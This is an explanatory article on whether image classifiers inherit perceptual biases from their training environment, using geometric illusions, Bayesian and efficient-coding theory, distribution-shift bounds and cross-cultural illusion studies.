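# Do Image Classifiers Carry the Biases of Their Training Environment into Unfamiliar Images?

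## Classifiers, training environments and geometric illusions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "bus", "dog" or "bicycle". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, mostly photographs. Each photograph reflects where the photographer was, what camera they used and what they thought was worth photographing. Researchers are now asking whether these circumstances have a lasting effect on how a network handles other pictures, much as they have long asked whether people's surroundings affect how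 they see.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. It outputs one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. Most classifiers use one of two network designs to compute these scores.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid of pixels. Each filter is a small square of weights that produces a large output where the pixels underneath match its pattern, such as a step from dark to light. The next layer slides its own filters over those outputs, so each layer draws on a wider area of the picture than the one before. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes and disputes the usual account, in which early layers respond to edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the network eventually has enough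 information to identify a car.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. An image of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches when each patch is P pixels on a side, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the start of the sequence. In each later layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. At the end, a small output stage called the classification head computes the label scores from the classification token alone.

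The designs differ in how much geometry is built in before training. A convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together, and when an object moves across the picture, the network's responses to it move too. A transformer has very little built-in geometry. Its position vectors initially carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn spatial relations in training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, the disadvantage disappeared, and the best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. A design with less built in might learn more from its training photographs, including their biases, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

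Training works much the same way for both. The weights start as random numbers. The procedure runs a batch of images through the network, converts the scores into probabilities and computes a penalty, commonly −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this with the next batch. Training therefore fits only the average penalty over the training images, and it tends to keep any feature that lowers that average, whether it is the outline of a bus or the grey of the road beneath it. Kinds of pictures that never appear in training don't affect the weights.

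### City photographs, country roads

Suppose a company trains a classifier on street photographs from a large city and then sells it to farmers. The classifier's training environment is the set of places, objects, cameras and viewpoints that produced its training images, along with the statistics of those images, such as how often edges run vertical, how often a dog stands in front of a wall, and how high off the ground the camera was. Farms differ in most of these respects. Distribution shift is the general name for such a difference between the distribution of the training images and that of the images a classifier is used on.

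Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts in them, give the idea a convenient form. They treat data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital, one wildlife camera or one region of the world. If $P_d$ is the distribution of data within domain $d$, the training distribution is

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

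and the distribution in use has the same form with other proportions $q_d$. If the company's archive holds no country pictures at all, the farmers have a problem of "domain generalization". If it holds two in every hundred, the countryside is merely scarce, and the problem is a "subpopulation shift".

An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that is absent from a classifier's training images or very rare among them, so the same picture can be out-of-distribution for one classifier and not for another. A sketch of a bus, for example, is unusual for a classifier trained on ImageNet but fairly ordinary for a network trained on LAION-200M, a web-scraped set of some 200 million pictures. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a program that separates natural images from "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings and graphics with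 flat or simplified textures. They estimate that renditions make up about 1.2% of ImageNet's training images and nearly 14% of LAION-200M. Under much stricter criteria, the shares are still at least 0.4% and 7.9%.

CLIP, a network that learns from images and their captions, largely loses its ability to recognize drawings when its training data contains none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a version on natural images only, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which CLIP trained only on natural images scored 19.5% on sketches and 0.8% on quick doodles. Adding other styles to the training data, but still not the one being tested, raised the scores to 30.1% and 4.8%.

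### Lower accuracy, acquired bias, built-in bias

The farmers find that their classifier makes more mistakes than advertised in the brochure. This drop in accuracy does not establish that the classifier has carried over biases from its city training images, because country images may be harder to classify. Animals can be far away, half hidden by hedges or in fog, and a classifier trained only on farm images might do no better.

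A real case of moving networks between urban and rural scenes is just as hard to interpret. *Segmenting across places* (2022) studies networks that label land cover in satellite images. When networks trained on urban scenes were tested on rural ones, accuracy for the road class fell by 41%, compared with only 4% in the opposite direction. Accuracy for forest fell by 53% from rural to urban scenes but rose by 33% from urban to rural. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, accuracy should not improve for any class in the new setting. Presumably forest is easier to label where there is a lot of it.

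In one example from outside vision, matching the training data to the people concerned did not help. Koh and colleagues trained a model on records of New York police stops to predict whether the person stopped had an illegal weapon. At a threshold that caught 60% of the weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians the model flagged had one, against 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. When they trained the model on the same number of records, all from Black pedestrians, the figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1%. They think the recorded features are noisier predictors for some groups, which changing the training set will not fix. Conversely, performance can hold up even when the training data come from a different environment. Koh and colleagues examined a shift between driving scenes from different locations and set it aside because performance did not fall.

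An environment-specific perceptual bias is a systematic tendency in how a network represents or judges images, and it would be different if the training images had come from another environment. For example, the city classifier might respond to any pair of converging lines as it responds to a street running away from the camera. This could lower its accuracy on farm images, leave it unchanged, or occasionally raise it. A built-in bias is a systematic tendency that comes from the architecture or the learning procedure, regardless of the training images. For example, the borders between a transformer's patches are in the same places in every image, so any distortion they cause would affect both the city network and the farm network.

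Accuracy is a poor guide to either sort of bias, so researchers have to measure bias directly. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compares several biases in 48 ImageNet models, including their reliance on texture or shape and on coarse or fine detail, with the models' performance on ordinary, corrupted, conceptually altered and adversarial images. No single bias correlated with performance across all these types of image.

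To tell an environment-specific bias from a built-in one, researchers can change the training environment, hold everything else fixed and see whether the bias changes. For example, they can train two networks with the same architecture, learning procedure, and numbers of images and classes, one on images from the city and the other on images from the country, then measure the same bias in both with the same pictures. If b(A, E) is the strength of the bias in a network of design A trained in environment E, the effect of the environment is b(A, city) − b(A, country). This difference has to be larger than the variation from repeating the training with new random starting weights.

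In Memo Akten's art project *Learning to See* (2020), networks with the same architecture, some trained on ocean waves and others on flowers, produce radically different pictures from the same live camera image. This illustrates the idea but is not evidence about classifiers, because these networks generate images instead of labelling them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* reports a similar effect in classifiers, whose bias changed from texture to shape when they were trained on a different dataset.

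A bias can depend on both the training data and the architecture. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the tendency of ImageNet networks to match objects by shape partly to the statistics of ImageNet and partly to the architecture that extracts them. If a bias persists when the environment changes from city to country, it is probably built in, but it could instead come from something both environments share, such as gravity, a horizon or photographers who hold the camera level.

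### The illusion figures

A geometric illusion is a figure in which surrounding lines or shapes, called the inducer, change the apparent length, size, angle or alignment of the part an observer judges, called the target. Most research on these illusions in people and machines uses five figures.

| Figure | What is on the page | Target | Inducer | Usual human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | A straight shaft with two short fins at each end | The shaft | The fins | The shaft looks too long or too short, depending on the fins |
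| Ponzo | Two equal horizontal bars, one above the other, across lines that converge upwards like railway tracks | The bars | The converging lines | The upper bar looks longer |
| Ebbinghaus | A circle in a ring of other circles | The central circle | The ring | The circle looks smaller among large neighbours, larger among small ones |
| Poggendorff | A slanting line that disappears behind an upright strip and comes out on the other side | The two visible slanting segments | The strip's vertical edges | The segments look out of line |
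| Vertical–horizontal | An upright line and a flat line of equal length, forming an L or an upside-down T | The upright line | The flat line | The upright looks longer |

The vertical–horizontal figure fits the scheme poorly because the horizontal line is both the inducer and the line that the observer compares with the target.

Papers on the Müller-Lyer illusion use "inward" and "outward" in opposite senses, and a reader who misses the difference will take a human-like result for its reverse. In the fins-out figure, the fins spread beyond the ends of the shaft, and the shaft looks longer. In the fins-in figure, the fins fold back over the shaft, as on a double-headed arrow, and it looks shorter. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), a set of illusion figures and other test images for neural networks, uses "outward" for the fins that make the shaft look longer, following the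 direction of their free ends. Watanabe, Nakamura and Fujita, in *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019*, call the same figure "inward-pointing", following the point of the arrow. *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition* (Zeman, Obst and colleagues, 2013) avoids the ambiguity by using "arrowtails" for the figure that looks longer and "arrowheads" for the one that looks shorter.

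The standard way to measure an illusion in people is adjustment. In *Susceptibility to geometrical visual illusions in Parkinson's disorder*, one bar of the Ponzo figure stayed at 100 pixels while the other started at 50 or 150 pixels, and participants adjusted it until the two looked equal. The physical ratio at which an observer judges two targets equal is the point of subjective equality. Someone who sets the lower bar to 108 pixels to match an upper bar of 100 has a ratio of 1.08, an illusion of 8%. Many experimenters also swap the roles of the parts. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, a study of thirteen illusions, participants adjusted each part to match the other twice, for 52 trials in all. An image classifier cannot adjust a line, so researchers vary the lengths and find the ratio at which its output flips.

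### Why anyone would show these to a classifier

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) calls illusions a classic benchmark for comparing artificial networks with biological vision. They suit this purpose because whoever draws the figure chooses the lengths, so the right answer is known. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* (Zeman, Obst and Brooks, 2014) notes that illusions expose a disparity between perception and objective reality, and that experimenters can manipulate the figures methodically. They can change one feature and keep the rest fixed. In the Ebbinghaus figures of *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, for example, the surrounding circles are either 150 or 50 pixels across.

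Biscione and colleagues criticize most comparisons of networks with human vision for only observing responses to natural images, in which several cues occur together. A network that classifies by texture can then predict the brain activity of an animal that classifies by shape. Their own figures come with controls. For the Müller-Lyer test, they scatter the fins at random around the canvas, away from the shaft, so that a network can learn to report length in the presence of fins before it is shown an assembled figure.

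Line drawings are also rare in photographic training sets, so a bias that appears in one has carried over to an unfamiliar kind of image. But while people recognise line drawings the first time they see them, networks trained on photographs do poorly, as Biscione and colleagues note. If such a network shows no illusion, it may have no bias, or it may have failed to interpret the drawing.

The figures are also odd probes because nobody trained the classifier to judge length. It has an output for "bus" but none for "longer", and since a bus remains a bus at any size in the picture, training may even favour weights that discard information about length. Researchers therefore need a readout, a procedure that turns the network's internal activations into a judgement such as "this line is longer", and the readout can add its own errors. Before testing their model on the illusion, for instance,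 Zeman and colleagues had to train it to sort lines into short and long, which it did with over 90% accuracy.

Even if a network clearly showed an illusion, that would not establish what caused it. According to the carpentered world hypothesis, people are susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion because they live among straight edges and right angles. But the illusion occurs even in fish, so Biscione and colleagues suspect that it comes from the architecture of the visual system rather than the training environment.

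The question about classifiers therefore has three parts, and evidence on one does not settle the others. The first is whether a network acquires a bias from its environment, so that a copy trained on city images and a copy trained on country images give different results on the same test. The second is whether the bias persists on images unlike any in training, such as a bare line drawing, or fades once the familiar surroundings are gone. The third is whether the bias matters in use, since a network could misjudge every Ponzo figure and still label the farmer's cows correctly.

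## Theory: why learned statistics should affect judgements of new images

Suppose two copies of a classifier, one trained on city photographs and the other on country photographs, both receive a plain drawing of two lines. Nothing in the drawing comes from either place, so it isn't obvious why the two networks should respond differently. Theories of Bayesian perception and of how brains and networks learn to favour common features predict particular biases. Research on machine learning under distribution shift is less specific, and mainly predicts how badly or erratically a network may perform on new images. Nobody developed these theories to explain how classifiers respond to illusion figures, so all of them need some extension to apply here.

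### The best guess from a poor measurement

The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz held that what people see is their best guess about the world, given their sensory data and their past experience. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. If s is the true value of something, such as the length of a line, and m is a noisy measurement of it, then

$$p(s \mid m) \propto p(m \mid s)\,p(s)$$

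The prior, p(s), is how common each length s is in the observer's environment. The likelihood, p(m | s), is how probable the measurement m would be if the true length were s.

Suppose that lines in the city have a mean length of 10 and lines in the country a mean of 14, with a standard deviation of 2 in both places. An observer from each place measures the same line and gets 12. If the priors and the measurement noise are Gaussian (bell-shaped), each observer's best estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the local mean μ:

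$$\hat{s} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{2^2}{2^2+\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Noise σ | Weight on the measurement | City estimate | Country estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 13.6 |

For the same measurement, the estimates differ more as the measurement becomes less reliable. The training environment therefore has more influence on judgements of less informative images. An experimenter looking for environment-specific biases should test faint, blurred or tiny figures as well as clean ones.

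Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, used this reasoning to explain mistakes that people make about movement. They assumed that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero speed. For stripes moving at speed v, their formula reduces to

$$\hat{v} = v\,\frac{G}{G + \sigma^2/\sigma_p^2}$$

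where G is the sum of the squared brightness gradients in the image and σₚ is the spread of the prior. If G is nine times σ²/σₚ², the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third cuts G to a ninth, and the estimate falls to 50%. People do see faint stripes as slower than bold ones, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

The same model explains why a thin rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally when it is faint, whereas a fat one seems to move horizontally at both low and high contrast. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio σ/σₚ, and varying it a hundredfold didn't change the pattern. In a commentary published with the paper, Geisler wrote that human vision may be closer to optimal than people once believed.

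Ordinary training gives an image classifier something like a prior, though not an explicit one. The training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Its average is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions of labels among training images that look alike. If a city archive has nine buses for every tractor, a well-trained city network should give "bus" a probability of 0.9 for a blurred picture equally typical of both, while a country network trained on the reverse proportions should give it 0.1. This holds only for pictures that resemble many training images. A bare line drawing may resemble none, in which case the penalty does little to constrain the output.

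Even for human vision, the prior is a weak point in the explanation. Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence that slow movements are more common, and a theorist who can choose any prior can explain a great many illusions. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* points out that speeds at the eye are hard to measure because they depend on how people move their eyes, heads and bodies. Orientations are easier to measure, and the same review describes an experiment in which people compared the orientations of patterns. Their judgements were biased towards horizontal and vertical when the orientations were uncertain. The priors that the experimenters inferred from these judgements matched the distribution of orientations in a collection of photographs.

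But people's judgements also err away from what is common. In *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), ten people judged the orientation of gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), and a grating slightly clockwise of vertical looked more clockwise than it was. People mostly move straight ahead, so standard Bayesian models predict that they will judge their heading (direction of travel) to be closer to straight ahead than it is. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* notes that such models cannot explain errors away from straight ahead.

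One remedy is to assume that observers measure common values more precisely than rare ones. Under this assumption, according to *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects*, noise in the stimulus pulls estimates towards the common values, while noise inside the observer can push them away. The table above assumes equal noise at every length, so both estimates move towards the local mean. The Bayesian account is compatible with a bias in either direction unless researchers know where the uncertainty enters a network.

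### Finer coding for common features

According to the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory systems spend their limited resources on the stimuli they meet most often. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, worked out what this should mean for a population of N neurons, each responding to a narrow range of some quantity s, such as the orientation of an edge. The population also has a limited budget, R, of electrical pulses. If p(s) is how often s occurs, d(s) the density of neurons near s and g(s) their maximum response, the problem is to maximise

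$$\int p(s)\,\log\!\left[d(s)^2 g(s)\right]ds \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int d(s)\,ds = N, \quad \int p(s)\,g(s)\,ds = R$$

The solution is d(s) = Np(s) and g(s) = R, so more neurons should be tuned to common values, and all neurons should respond equally strongly. Fisher information measures how well an ideal observer could detect small changes in a stimulus from the neurons' responses. In this model it is proportional to d²g, and so to p(s)², the square of how common the value is. If vertical edges are twice as common as diagonal ones, they get twice as many neurons and four times the Fisher information, and the smallest tilt an ideal observer can detect is half as large for vertical edges as for diagonal ones.

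Ganguli and Simoncelli compared these predictions with published data on two properties of sound and three of vision, including orientation. The predicted curves for human discrimination were close to the data, and the predicted curves for the width of neurons' response ranges explained between 40% and 69% of the variance. Ganguli and Simoncelli rescaled each curve to fit the data, so the comparison tested only the curve's shape. For speed, they had no good environmental measurements and inferred how often each speed occurs from people's discrimination thresholds, so that case doesn't test whether the environment predicts perception.

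The squared-frequency law can also change if we change the prior, the encoding model, the limit on capacity or the measure of what counts as a good result, which together define an efficient code in *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026). And the law describes sensitivity, which is only indirectly related to illusions. A network might detect tiny tilts near vertical and still judge every length correctly, unless something in the readout turns the uneven sensitivity into a wrong answer.

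For classifiers, it is hard to identify the scarce resource. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* that the ImageNet networks they studied add no noise when in use, have inner layers with more units than the image has pixels, and belong to a class of networks that can memorise millions of random patterns. Yet these networks were most sensitive to changes near the cardinal orientations, horizontal and vertical, which are also the most common in photographs. Benjamin and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in the training procedure.

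### What gradient descent learns first

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights that lower the penalty. The simplest network Benjamin and colleagues analysed has one layer and no nonlinear steps, and is trained to reproduce its input. It could do this perfectly by copying everything, so neither the task nor the architecture favours any feature.

To follow the training, one can split the images into principal components, uncorrelated patterns of variation ranked by how much they vary across the dataset. In natural photographs, broad areas of light and dark vary a lot and fine detail varies little. If a component has variance v and the network's weight on it is w, its share of the squared error is v(1 − w)². Gradient descent then changes the weight at the rate

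$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2v(1-w), \qquad \text{so, starting from zero,} \qquad w(t) = 1 - e^{-2vt}$$

At t = 1, a component with variance 1 has a weight of 0.86 and a component with variance 0.1 has a weight of 0.18. The network's sensitivity to a component is w², so it is about 23 times as sensitive to the first. At t = 10, the weights are 1.00 and 0.86, and the ratio of sensitivities is only 1.3. The difference would vanish if training continued forever, so the bias comes from stopping training. If the two variances were swapped in another environment, a network trained there would have the opposite bias.

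Early in training w is roughly 2vt, so sensitivity is proportional to v². A feature present in a small fraction p of images has variance p(1 − p), or about p, so for a while this toy network follows the squared-frequency law without any budget of neurons or pulses. But very common features have low variance. A horizon at the same height in every training image would have zero variance, and gradient descent on this task would not learn it, although it would make a very strong Bayesian prior.

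Adding a layer strengthens the effect, because each weight's growth rate then also depends on its current value: dw/dt = 4vw(1 − w). If both weights start at 0.01, they reach 0.996 and 0.027 by t = 2.5, compared with 0.99 and 0.39 in the one-layer network. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a similar process in two-layer networks that start with small weights. The penalty stays level for long periods, then drops each time the network learns a new feature.

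In classification, unlike copying, a common feature may have nothing to do with the label. In Benjamin and colleagues' theory for labelled data, a linear network doesn't learn such a feature, however common it is. If two features correlate equally well with the label, the network learns the one with more variance first. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with a three-layer nonlinear network that sorted gratings into 60 bins by orientation. Some orientations appeared more often than others, so they removed labels at random from the common ones until the dataset held equal information about every label. The network was still more sensitive to the common orientations. Their results come from single networks, without repeated training runs, but retraining ImageNet networks on rotated or hue-shifted photographs also moved the networks' sensitivity at least partly towards the new statistics.

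Longer training might reverse the preference. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, analysed a linear convolutional network trained to predict labels. They found that after t steps of size η, the first layer's response to a component with variance λ² is proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda^2)^t}{\lambda}$$

At first this grows in proportion to λ, which favours the high-variance components. As t increases, it approaches 1/λ, which favours the low-variance ones. The end state, called whitening, removes the correlations between responses at different places in the image. Real networks stop in between and respond most to medium-sized detail. With a suitable t, the formula correlates at about 0.9 or higher with the first layers of real networks.

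Chowers and Weiss found nearly the same first-layer profile in networks trained on ImageNet, on celebrity faces and on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Training with random labels hardly changed this profile. When they artificially altered the statistics of the images, the profile changed as predicted, so the training environment does matter. But two ordinary collections of photographs, such as city and country scenes, may be too alike to produce visibly different first layers.

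In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) examine a proposal that early stages of vision whiten their input while later stages concentrate on whatever varies most. They built an eleven-layer network in which each layer keeps the highest-variance combinations of its inputs, and trained it on 10,000 images without labels. They then used the network's final-layer responses to group images, and asked people which of two groups best matched a third. People agreed with the network 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained version. High-variance features therefore seem to be meaningful to people, though this doesn't establish that an ordinary classifier favours them. Benjamin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their mathematics cannot identify the features that a nonlinear network learns first.

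### A limit on the damage

A company moving its classifier from city streets to farms would probably rather know how many mistakes to expect than which features the network learned first. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for classifiers with two labels. If h is a classifier, S the source environment it trained in and T the target environment where it works, then

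$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the two environments. The divergence d(S, T) depends on how differently a pair of classifiers can disagree in the two places:

$$d(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h,h'}\left|\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\right|$$

The pair can be any two classifiers that the chosen design can produce. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that design can achieve.

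Suppose a classifier that separates buses from tractors has an error rate of 5% on city images. Of all pairs of classifiers, the pair whose disagreement rate differs most between the two places disagrees on 10% of city images and 40% of farm images, so half the divergence is 0.30. The classifier with the lowest combined error is wrong on 2% of images in each place, so λ is 0.04. The farm error is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.39, or 39%.

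The proof is short. If the company's classifier is wrong about a farm image, either the best joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on farm images is at most their rate on city images plus half the divergence. On city images, that rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. Adding these up gives the bound.

Researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell the two environments apart, but they need labels from the target environment to estimate λ. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the bound is loose because the divergence uses the worst possible pair of classifiers. A flexible enough network design could produce two classifiers that agree on every city photograph and disagree on every farm photograph. Half the divergence would then be 1, and the upper bound on the error would be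 above 100%.

Making the environments look alike, for instance by adjusting the network until its features no longer reveal which environment an image came from, doesn't guarantee success either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this can fail when no classifier works well in both environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the environment itself may be informative about the label, and that no method using only source data can guarantee a low error on every possible target. For example, two target environments could contain the same unfamiliar images with opposite labels. Any image a classifier gets right in one, it gets wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and nothing in the training data indicates which environment the classifier will be used in.

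In the farm example, the actual error could be 39% or 3%. The bound also doesn't predict which mistakes the classifier will make, such as calling tractors buses or buses tractors. Both d and λ stay the same if source and target are swapped, but real shifts can have different effects in each direction, as the results for roads in *Segmenting across places* showed.

### Equal scores, different networks

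D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the training environment often doesn't determine what a network learns, whereas the discussion so far has assumed one typical effect. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out images from the training environment. Such networks can use different features and behave differently on images from other environments.

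They distinguish this from cases where relying on the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. Some photographs of skin lesions contain ink marks that doctors made around suspicious spots. The ink predicts the diagnosis, so any network trained to maximise accuracy on those photographs will tend to use it, and repeated training runs should share the fault. With underspecification, different solutions fit the data equally well, and an arbitrary choice such as the random starting weights determines which one the network learns.

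The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and D is 5 days, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 10 days. Both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well, although they imply different epidemics later. D'Amour and colleagues show fitted curves that agree on the early data but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

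They also prove a version for very wide networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. Two such networks that differ only in the random layer have nearly the same error on training-like data. But a small shift in the inputs, designed against one network, can triple its error while barely changing the other's. In a genetic example, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well on British participants. The rank correlation between performance on those participants and performance on the "non-British" group was 0.135, so the British results were almost useless for choosing a predictor for the other group.

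D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points, so it is no real reason to prefer one copy over another. In every application they examined, including image classification and medical imaging, they found that arbitrary choices like the seed affected performance on tests of behaviour that the standard evaluation doesn't cover.

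This is why the comparison of city and country networks needs several training runs in each place. Half the city networks might overestimate a line and half underestimate it, so every network would have a bias but the city would have no systematic effect. Underspecification doesn't predict how large this scatter will be or where its centre will lie. The scatter may not arise in the first layer, since Chowers and Weiss found correlations of 0.97 or higher between first-layer profiles from different seeds. Researchers would do better to look for it in the later layers and the final judgements.

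### Are illusions out-of-distribution errors?

Weiss and colleagues attribute motion illusions to a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions". Their conclusion differs from a popular comparison that treats optical illusions as the human version of out-of-distribution errors. On that view, the visual system summarises scenes using assumptions that usually hold, and an illusion is an unusual picture on which they fail. Studying illusions in people would then amount to studying the same thing as failures in classifiers.

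In the example of the lines, with a noise of 2, the city observer's estimate is halfway between the measurement and 10. A line whose true length is 12 therefore looks 11 units long on average, even though plenty of city lines are 12 units long. So systematic misjudgement can occur without an out-of-distribution image. It doesn't imply poor design either, because the observer's average squared error over all city lines is 2, against 4 for someone who relies on the measurement alone. If the observer moves to the country and keeps the same habits, this distribution shift raises the average squared error to 6, although the bias was already present in the city.

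The tilt illusion supports the Bayesian reply. Stripes inside a ring of differently oriented stripes appear to tilt away from the ring's orientation. Zhang and colleagues showed such patterns to ten participants in a brain scanner, for 1,200 trials each. An oriented ring raised the Fisher information, a measure of precision, for orientations close to its own, both in the participants' judgements and in their visual cortex. Neighbouring parts of natural scenes tend to have similar orientations, and the increase resembled the distribution of those similarities. A Bayesian model using the precision measured in the brain reproduced the illusion. The researchers had to assume that the ring also acts as a boundary between categories, and they acknowledge that some of the error may arise when people decide on an answer. Still, this evidence suggests that the illusion comes from a visual system well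 suited to ordinary scenes.

The out-of-distribution account is more plausible for figures like the Ponzo illusion, if observers treat converging lines as a sign of depth when the lines are flat on a page. Even then, a Bayesian can reply that depth was the better guess. Whether that is true depends on how often such lines recede in the world, which is why the neuroscientists Catherine Howe and Dale Purves measured the geometry of real scenes.

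A classifier might misjudge a line drawing because it is making a best guess based on its training statistics, or because it is failing on an unfamiliar kind of picture. In the first case, city and country networks should differ in the direction that their statistics predict, and the difference should recur across random seeds and usually grow as the figure gets fainter. In the second case, the error could change direction from one seed to the next and need not be related to the statistics of either place. A human-like error from one network on one clean figure is compatible with both explanations.

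## Illusions across cultures, species and early experience

Psychologists were comparing people from different surroundings long before researchers could train two copies of a network in different places. If childhood surroundings affect how people see, someone from a camp in the Kalahari and someone from a Chicago suburb may judge the same line drawing differently. These comparisons are less controlled than the one between city and country networks, since people from different places also differ in language, schooling and familiarity with psychologists. Still, they made the Müller-Lyer illusion the best-known example of a bias that people supposedly learn from their surroundings. Critics of that idea now cite experiments on fish, parrots and children who had just gained sight.

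### Corners and distance

The carpentered world hypothesis starts from the fact that people in industrial towns live among right-angled rooms and buildings. In 1963 the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that their corners look like upright Müller-Lyer figures. Seen from inside a room, the far corner is a vertical edge whose ends branch outwards where the walls meet the ceiling and floor, as in the fins-out figure. Seen from outside a house, the nearest corner is a vertical edge with the roofline and the base of the walls running back from it on both sides, as in the fins-in figure.

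People who see thousands of such corners could learn that fins-out edges tend to be far away and fins-in edges near. An object's length is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it takes up at the eye, so if two edges take up the same angle, and one is 3 metres away and the other 3.6, the farther edge is 20% longer. On a flat page both shafts are equally far away, but someone who has learned to allow for distance will still see the fins-out shaft as longer. The hypothesis predicts that people who grew up without right-angled corners will see the illusion weakly or not at all.

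Gregory cited as evidence a report that Zulus, who lived in round huts, did not experience such illusions. He also cited the case of a man who had lost his sight in infancy, regained it through surgery about fifty years later, and was largely free of illusions.

### Sixteen samples and a sliding box

The first measurements outside the industrial world predate the hypothesis. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers joined a Cambridge expedition to the Torres Strait, which set up a laboratory on Murray Island (Titchener, 1916, *On Ethnological Tests of Sensation and Perception*). Each participant made ten settings on a sliding device, adjusting it until two Müller-Lyer lines looked equal. Every islander set the fins-out line shorter than the fins-in line, so they all saw the illusion, but Rivers (1901) found it "distinctly less marked" than in English adults. He suspected that the islanders focused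 on the task differently.

Rivers (1905) used a better instrument in India and found that the illusion was weaker among the Todas, who were herders, than among the English. But the Uralis and Sholagas, who lived in the jungle, had the strongest illusion of any group he tested.

Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966) reported a much larger, six-year study in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception*. Its first results had appeared in 1963. They collected answers from 1,878 people in sixteen samples, most from Africa and others from the Philippines and the United States. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, fieldworkers showed each person twelve drawings, in which the difference in length between the two lines varied, and asked which line was longer. To reduce misunderstandings, the researchers left gaps between the shafts and the fins, printed the shafts and fins in different colours, and began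 with a short comprehension test.

Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, plot the results as points of subjective equality. American undergraduates needed the fins-in shaft to be about a fifth longer before the two shafts looked equal. The difference needed was indistinguishable from zero for San hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari.

The vertical–horizontal illusion showed the opposite pattern. European and American samples had fairly low scores, and many non-Western samples scored significantly higher. Segall and colleagues had predicted this too. On an open plain, a long stretch of ground looks short vertically in the image that reaches the eye, so people who live there should learn to read short verticals as long distances. People in dense forest rarely see far, so they should have the weakest illusion. The results matched these predictions, with a few exceptions.

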